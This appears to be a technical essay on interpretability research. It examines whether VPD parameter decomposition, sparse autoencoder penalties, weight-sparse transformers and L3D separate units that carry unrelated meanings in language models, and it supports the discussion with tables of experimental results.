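| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", with even more confidence than the original model, but not enough to counteract the other pathways that an adversary can leave switched on. They also work for "The lady lost", which makes them look like a general explanation. An interpreter who stopped there could explain the prediction in terms of gender and verbs, but not why one of the six also responds to scientific text.

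The model predicts "his" after "The prince lost" with a probability of 0.512, and 95 of the 150 subcomponents reappear at the same positions. The path from "prince" runs through units that respond to both men and women, though more often to men. When the group ran the "princess" prompt with only the six main subcomponents from the "prince" prompt, the model predicted "his". This suggests that "his" is the default and that the path through the mixed subcomponent overrides it.

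That subcomponent's function in scientific text is still unknown. It may have a second function there, or the contexts in which it is active may share some property that nobody has noticed. Ablating it only in scientific passages and checking which predictions change would help distinguish these possibilities. The group doesn't report this experiment, or whether the two kinds of text give activations of opposite sign.

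### Mixed subcomponents that remain

Goodfire writes that the subcomponents "often activate in coherent semantic or syntactic contexts". The exceptions aren't confined to one circuit. Several come from a second case study, in which the model has to close the bracket in "<u,v>". The last column gives guesses at what the contexts might have in common:

| Location | Contexts | Possible single meaning |
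|---|---|---|
| First layer, MLP down | Women and female names; scientific and other text | None obvious |
| Second layer, attention output | An angle bracket still open; a backslash just before | A tag or command in progress |
| Second layer, attention output | Short stretches that seem to run from one delimiter to another | Unclear |
| Third layer, attention output | Inside angle brackets; chat messages, especially line breaks | Chat logs, which often put names in angle brackets |
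| Third layer, MLP down | An object pronoun about to come, among other things | Unclear |

The guesses could be wrong, but they show why a list of contexts that look unrelated isn't enough to show that a subcomponent has unrelated meanings. The researchers couldn't work out which delimiters the subcomponent in the third row was responding to, yet the automatic labeller had confidently labelled it "fires on names, citations, proper nouns and formatting tokens".

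There is no estimate of how common bisemantic subcomponents are. Bushnaq and colleagues list the five output subcomponents that align best with each of the second layer's six heads, 18 in total after removing repeats. The labeller described one as a "heterogeneous subcomponent" without a clear pattern, and two others as contrasts between kinds of token. But these 18 were selected for their alignment with the heads rather than at random, and a clear label can omit a second meaning.

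The decomposition of the second layer may be worse than that of the others. This layer has far fewer subcomponents in use than any other, and those in its MLP interact unusually often by acting on the same neurons at the same time. The group calls its decomposition "somewhat pathological". The group also expects too few subcomponents, each with too many meanings, when the frequency weight is too low. The single weight used for the whole model may have been too low for this layer, or the layer may simply do less.

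In an informal follow-up with the same model and decomposition, the hackathon project *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* trained the model further by adjusting chosen subcomponents. Performance improved immediately after a switch to the single subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. This is consistent with the idea that subcomponents with one meaning are easier to control, but it is a single case, and the chosen subcomponent may have differed from the others in more than its description.

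### Tests on larger models

The least favourable evidence comes from Cao and colleagues, who compared VPD with their own method on one weight matrix from each of three larger models. Their method ties every weight component to a feature of the model's activations and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output directly. VPD's training signal instead comes from the model's final predictions, so it has to pass back through all the later layers.

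Both methods trained on two billion tokens with an average of 32 active components. The team then ran intruder detection on 200 components per method, with the same 20% chance level. For 500 components, they also measured overlap: the number of tokens on which two components are both active, divided by the number on which at least one is. These are the results for an MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B:

| Method | Intruder score | Average overlap |
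|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.62 | 0.03 |

VPD's score is no better than guessing. An overlap of 0.44 means two equally common components share about 61% of their tokens, so this VPD run had barely separated the matrix into different roles. The other method also did clearly better on the attention output matrix from Qwen-3-8B.

The comparison isn't a straightforward replication, because Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices of a small model together. Their method, VPD, also needs careful tuning, which a rival team may not have managed for every model. VPD's training signal did have a problem in the larger models, since adding a loss on the matrix's own output improved VPD's coherence and overlap, though not to the level of Cao and colleagues' method. When Cao and colleagues tried VPD's ablation losses in their method, the effects were mixed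 or negative, so they left those losses out.

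## Do simplicity penalties separate meanings in other kinds of unit?

Researchers have also applied simplicity penalties to lists of activations, to networks during training, and to directions in weight space. Some varied the strength of a penalty and checked whether the units became less mixed, a comparison that is missing for VPD.

### What a sparse autoencoder counts as simple

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations $x$ from a trained model as a much longer list $z$, in which most numbers are zero, and then reconstructs $x$ from $z$:

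$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}^\top z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number in $z$ is the activation of one dictionary entry, or latent. A latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. These correspond to the read and write directions of a subcomponent. The function $\sigma$ usually turns negative values into zero. Training minimises

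$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The sparsity penalty $S(z)$ either counts the active latents or adds up their activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A TopK autoencoder doesn't need this penalty because its $\sigma$ keeps only the $K$ largest values.

In every version, a description is simple if few latents are active at a time. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, pointed out in 2025 that a count of active latents depends only on their average frequency. One latent active on 2% of tokens is penalized as much as two active on 1% each. VPD's importance-minimality loss has the same property.

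Reconstruction error also discourages an autoencoder from combining unrelated meanings in one latent. A latent adds the same direction to the reconstruction whenever it is active, so a latent for both closing brackets and women's names would reconstruct at least one of them incorrectly. It can't use opposite signs for the two either, because its activation is never negative. Concepts that often occur together are therefore the most likely to share a latent.

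### How a strict limit mixes concepts

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study this risk on artificial data, where they know the true concepts. Each list of activations is the sum of the directions of whichever concepts are present. They measure how mixed a dictionary of $m$ latents is with

$$P = 1 - \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{\ell}\, c_{i\ell}^2,$$

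where $c_{i\ell}$ is the cosine similarity between latent $i$ and concept $\ell$. This is the average of the latents' individual scores. A latent scores 0 if it points along a single concept, and 0.5 if it lies halfway between two concepts at right angles. Squaring removes the sign, so a latent that pointed along one concept and directly away from another would also score 0. The theory avoids this case by assuming that all concepts are at right angles, but the measure would miss an antipodal pair.

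Suppose a dictionary has only two latents for three concepts: quotations, questions and numbers. They occur as follows:

- 40 positions have a quoted question.
- 35 have a quotation alone.
- 25 have a quotation and a number.
- 60 have a number alone.
- 5 have a question alone.

One dictionary has a latent for quotations and another for numbers, and ignores questions. An alternative has a latent for quoted questions, which adds both concepts when both are present, and a latent for numbers. Each missing concept adds 1 to the error:

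| Dictionary | Error if two latents may be active | Total activations | Error if only one may be active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations; numbers | 45 | 185 | 70 |
| Quoted questions; numbers | 65 | 125 | 65 |

The dictionary with separate concepts has the lower error when two latents may be active at once, but the mixed dictionary has the lower error when only one may be. A penalty on the number of active latents has a similar effect. Mixing adds 20 to the error and saves 60 activations, so it lowers the total loss once $\lambda$ exceeds one third.

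Mencattini and colleagues derive the general conditions under which this kind of mixing beats separate latents. With two active latents, quotations must occur more often with a question than without one. With only one, quoted questions need only outnumber quotations that occur alone, which is easier to satisfy. Tightening the limit on active latents can therefore make a mixed latent optimal where a clean one was optimal before.

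"Quoted question" is arguably a valid concept. The measure gives this latent 0.5 because it takes the list of true concepts as given, and it would give the same score to a mixture of unrelated concepts. The theory therefore applies more to bundles of related concepts than to the unrelated pairs that make a unit bisemantic. In VPD, two jobs that never occur together can share a subcomponent without adding to the penalty.

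### A penalty on mixed latents

Mencattini and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, where an average of about 0.6 concepts were present at a time. They varied $K$ from 1 to 8 and added a penalty on latents that mix concepts, with weights from 0 to 100 and seven random seeds. Stricter limits on mixing raised the reconstruction error for a given number of active latents, or required more active latents for a given error. In a smaller demonstration with three latents and four concepts, the latents began close to single concepts and rotated into mixtures as training reduced the error.

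A penalty that targets mixed meanings directly can thus reduce them. But $P$ depends on the true concept directions, which nobody knows for a language model, so this is not yet a usable training method.

The paper's most general theorem, that a stricter limit on mixing can never improve the best achievable combination of error and sparsity, is also weaker than it sounds. The same is true of any added requirement, even one unrelated to meaning, because narrowing the choice of autoencoders can't improve the best one. The informative results show when the limit makes the best achievable combination worse.

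Mencattini and colleagues then used the theorem to test whether nine common measures track polysemanticity in existing autoencoders for Gemma models. If one autoencoder had both fewer active latents and a lower error than another, they expected it to be at least as mixed. The automatic interpretability score, for which a language model explains each latent, contradicted this expectation in 89% of pairs of TopK autoencoders. The best measure, sparse probing, contradicted it in 35%, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that no widely used measure clearly tracks polysemanticity. This conclusion seems too strong, because the theorem concerns the best possible autoencoders of a given kind. If two ordinary autoencoders are not equally well trained, the better trained one could easily have fewer active latents, a lower error and less mixing.

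However, a high average automatic score is weak evidence that latents correspond to anything the network uses. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on untrained transformers with random weights, and in many settings the scores were similar to those for trained transformers.

### A penalty on frequent latents

Smith and colleagues tried a penalty much closer to VPD's frequency-minimality loss. Many autoencoders have some latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and these often look uninterpretable. The team added a term that grows with the square of a latent's frequency $f$. Up to a constant factor, the penalty on each latent is

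$$f \left( 1 + \frac{f}{f_0} \right),$$

where $f_0$ sets the frequency at which the added term begins to dominate. The table shows how much an even split into two units that never overlap would reduce this penalty if $f_0$ were 10%, and how much it would reduce VPD's combined penalty with the published weights and batch size:

| Frequency before the split | Reduction with the squared term | Reduction in VPD |
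|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 7% |
| 2% | 8% | 9% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 12% |

The squared term strongly affects very frequent units but has almost no effect on rare ones. VPD's logarithm favours splitting at all frequencies, so it is better suited to separating two uncommon meanings in a bisemantic unit.

Smith and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on activations from Gemma 2 9B. The penalty removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction slightly worse at the same sparsity. The average interpretability score over all latents showed no clear pattern. When the team weighted each latent by its frequency, the autoencoders trained with the penalty tended to score better than the standard version. The team prefers this weighting because an unweighted average would give a high score to a dictionary made up mostly of interpretable latents for particular word pairs,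 even if a few uninterpretable latents did nearly all the reconstruction.

The team doubted that this was a real improvement, because the penalty might split a frequent, uninterpretable latent into several rarer, equally uninterpretable ones. They did not check what the original latents had turned into, so their experiment doesn't settle the question.

A reader raised a more basic objection in the comments on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the team's post that describes the penalty. Frequent latents might be axes of a multidimensional representation, so splitting them could lead away from the model's own features. The reader also found the penalty ad hoc, unlike ordinary sparsity, which relates to description length. One reply was that ad hoc training methods often work well if the evaluation measures the right thing, but the reader doubted that interpretability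 scores do. VPD's argument from numerical precision is an attempt at the kind of justification the reader wanted.

### Latents in opposite pairs

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) object to such penalties in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, citing an experiment. They took Gemma 2 2B's activations, removed all the directions that an autoencoder's frequent latents used, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned almost no frequent latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. Frequent latents therefore seem to reflect something in the activations.

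Many of these latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions, and scored each latent by its highest product. The product is close to 1 if both pairs of directions are nearly opposite. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

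*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains the pairs with a minimal case, an autoencoder that has to encode a single number. The best autoencoder has one latent if the number is usually zero, and two latents with opposite decoder directions if it usually isn't. The pairs disappear when latents can have negative activations, because one latent can then represent both directions.

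An autoencoder with non-negative latents automatically separates positive and negative activations, but an interpreter has to separate them by hand for a subcomponent. The ordinary sparsity penalty doesn't discourage this separation in the autoencoder, because at most one latent of an exactly opposite pair is active at a time. If VPD gave the two signs of an activation separate causal importances, interpreters could see which sign the model's output depends on, although the weights would still form a single subcomponent.

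Some of Sun and colleagues' latent pairs look like two sides of a single contrast. In one pair from an early layer, one latent fires on words that carry a lot of meaning and the other on proper nouns and function words. This resembles the contrast between function words and content words that Bushnaq and colleagues found in a value subcomponent. A single signed unit might describe this pair better than two units.

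The meanings of other pairs change from text to text. In one text, one latent of a pair seemed to track facts about a casino and the other the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two seemed to track healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and asked a language model judge which latent the continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs with the strongest effects, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it saw examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. A list of examples from many texts would make such latents look highly polysemantic, although each may have a single function, such as keeping track of the current topic. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the frequent latents and suspect that some are just noisy mixtures of rarer features.

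### Training a network with few connections

All these penalties concern how many latents are active and how often. They don't limit the computation behind each latent, whose encoder direction can draw on every number in the activations. The short note *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes activation sparsity, where each feature is active only occasionally, from circuit sparsity, where most features have no connection to one another. Setting most weights to zero guarantees circuit sparsity if one treats the network's own neurons and channels as its features.

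In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI, keeping only the largest entries of every weight matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually reduced the fraction of weights allowed to be nonzero, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model has only a few input and output connections, so it has little capacity to serve unrelated purposes.

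The models were trained on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, the team searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. At the same overall prediction loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense one.

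Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but the team has not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

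Units in a small circuit can have more than one meaning. In the circuit for closing strings, one neuron is positive after either kind of opening quotation mark. Another uses its sign to distinguish the two kinds, and is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. These two neurons and the two attention channels that read from them have 41 connections to the rest of the network. This circuit uses nine, so the other 32 could serve unrelated purposes. Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's units on general training text and found that some, but not all, had exactly one meaning. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also served other purposes, though much less than in dense models.

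They also limited how many units could be active, usually to a quarter. A moderate limit helped, but a stricter one gave a worse trade-off between ability and circuit size. With sparse weights, the models could have more units active at once without becoming polysemantic. This fits the autoencoder example because a tight limit on active units encourages packing more into each one, while a limit on connections discourages this.

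The search for small circuits can change what a unit appears to mean. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and found smaller circuits than in a dense model in most cases. But one unit that was positive on men's names in the full model was negative on women's names in the extracted circuit. The search also found a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow men's names with "is" and women's names with "when", compared with about ten units for an ordinary pronoun task. These results are evidence against the search method more than against sparse training. Drori also removed units by setting them to zero, which may distort circuits more than fixing them at their averages. A commenter recommended random or adversarial removal, as in VPD.

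Sparse training also differs from VPD and autoencoders in that it produces a new network instead of describing an existing one. If a dense network stores brackets and names in exactly opposite directions and doubles both with one weight, no penalty on the description can give each its own weight. Training a sparser network might separate them, but its circuits might not match those of the dense network.

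Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with bridges that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to a unit that helps predict colons had a weaker effect. The team calls these results preliminary.

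### The meaning of a single weight

The most direct test of meaning in sparse networks is on individual weights. A weight is the simplest kind of rank-one matrix, because it takes one number as input and contributes to one other. In the ping-pong network, single weights separate circuits that VPD's losses could leave merged.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, for example that the current token is "import" or "from". To score a rule, they put the weight back only where the rule holds and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned (the recovery). They then put it back only where the rule does not hold (the inverse):

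$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse})$$

A rule with a recovery of 0.9 and an inverse of 0.3 scores 0.7. To pass, a rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all positions. In the strictest version of the test, its average score on ten new samples of text also had to be reliably high:

| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes the strictest test |
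|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and training data. About six times as many nonzero weights passed in the sparse model as in the dense one. Part of the gap may come from measurement, since removing one weight from a dense model usually has a tiny effect that is hard to describe reliably.

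Some rules are lists, such as "th", "ode" and "b", so a weight with two unrelated meanings could pass the test. A weight with one meaning could also fail, because the rules use only nearby tokens and can't express ideas like "refers to a person". The test shows that sparse training makes more weights describable by these rules, which is related to having one meaning but easier to achieve.

The weights also show divisions inside neurons, and a neuron can look simpler than its input weights even when it has few connections. In Gao and colleagues' model, one neuron that seems to detect numbers has nine nonzero input weights, whose rules distinguish, among other things, one-, two- and three-digit numbers. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron for verbs of speech combines five roles, including a response to punctuation.

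### Directions that change the output

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, combine a limit on active units with a limit on their machinery. Their method, L3D, leaves the network unchanged and studies gradients, which show how small changes to the weights would affect its output. For each input, it computes the gradient of the difference between the network's output and its output on another, randomly chosen input. It then learns a set of directions in weight space from which it can rebuild these gradients:

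$$\nabla_W D \approx V^{\text{out}} \Lambda V^{\text{in}}\, \nabla_W D$$

Here $V^{\text{in}}$ measures how much of each direction a gradient contains, $\Lambda$ keeps only the largest values in a batch, and $V^{\text{out}}$ turns them back into a gradient. Each direction must have low rank, but it can span several weight matrices.

In the toy model of superposition with five features in two dimensions, L3D found one direction for each feature, almost exactly parallel to the original. L3D had only five directions to use, so the test could show whether it merged features but not whether it split them excessively. The reconstructed gradients had an error of 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features. They also report nearly perfect recovery in harder toy models, including ones whose circuits share weights. Their results on a transformer and an image network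 are preliminary.

L3D's loss can favour separating two jobs, whereas VPD's does so only with its frequency penalty. For a single weight matrix, the gradient at one position is a rank-one matrix whose read direction is the input. In the earlier example, the inputs are (1, 0) at brackets and (0, −1) at names. If both gradients have the same write direction, they are at right angles, and a single direction can capture, on average, at most half of their squared length. Two directions capture both completely, and each input still needs only one. The loss therefore favours the split, although the same reasoning would divide the single mechanism for months into twelve. If the two inputs are exact opposites, their gradients lie on one line, and L3D would leave the jobs together.

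L3D has this advantage because it describes changes to the weights rather than the weights themselves. Its directions don't have to add up to the original network, so they can indicate which changes would affect how the network processes an input without accounting for everything the network computes. In the toy model of superposition, moving the weights far enough along one direction switched off the corresponding feature, but Chrisman and colleagues warn that this is less straightforward in more complex networks.
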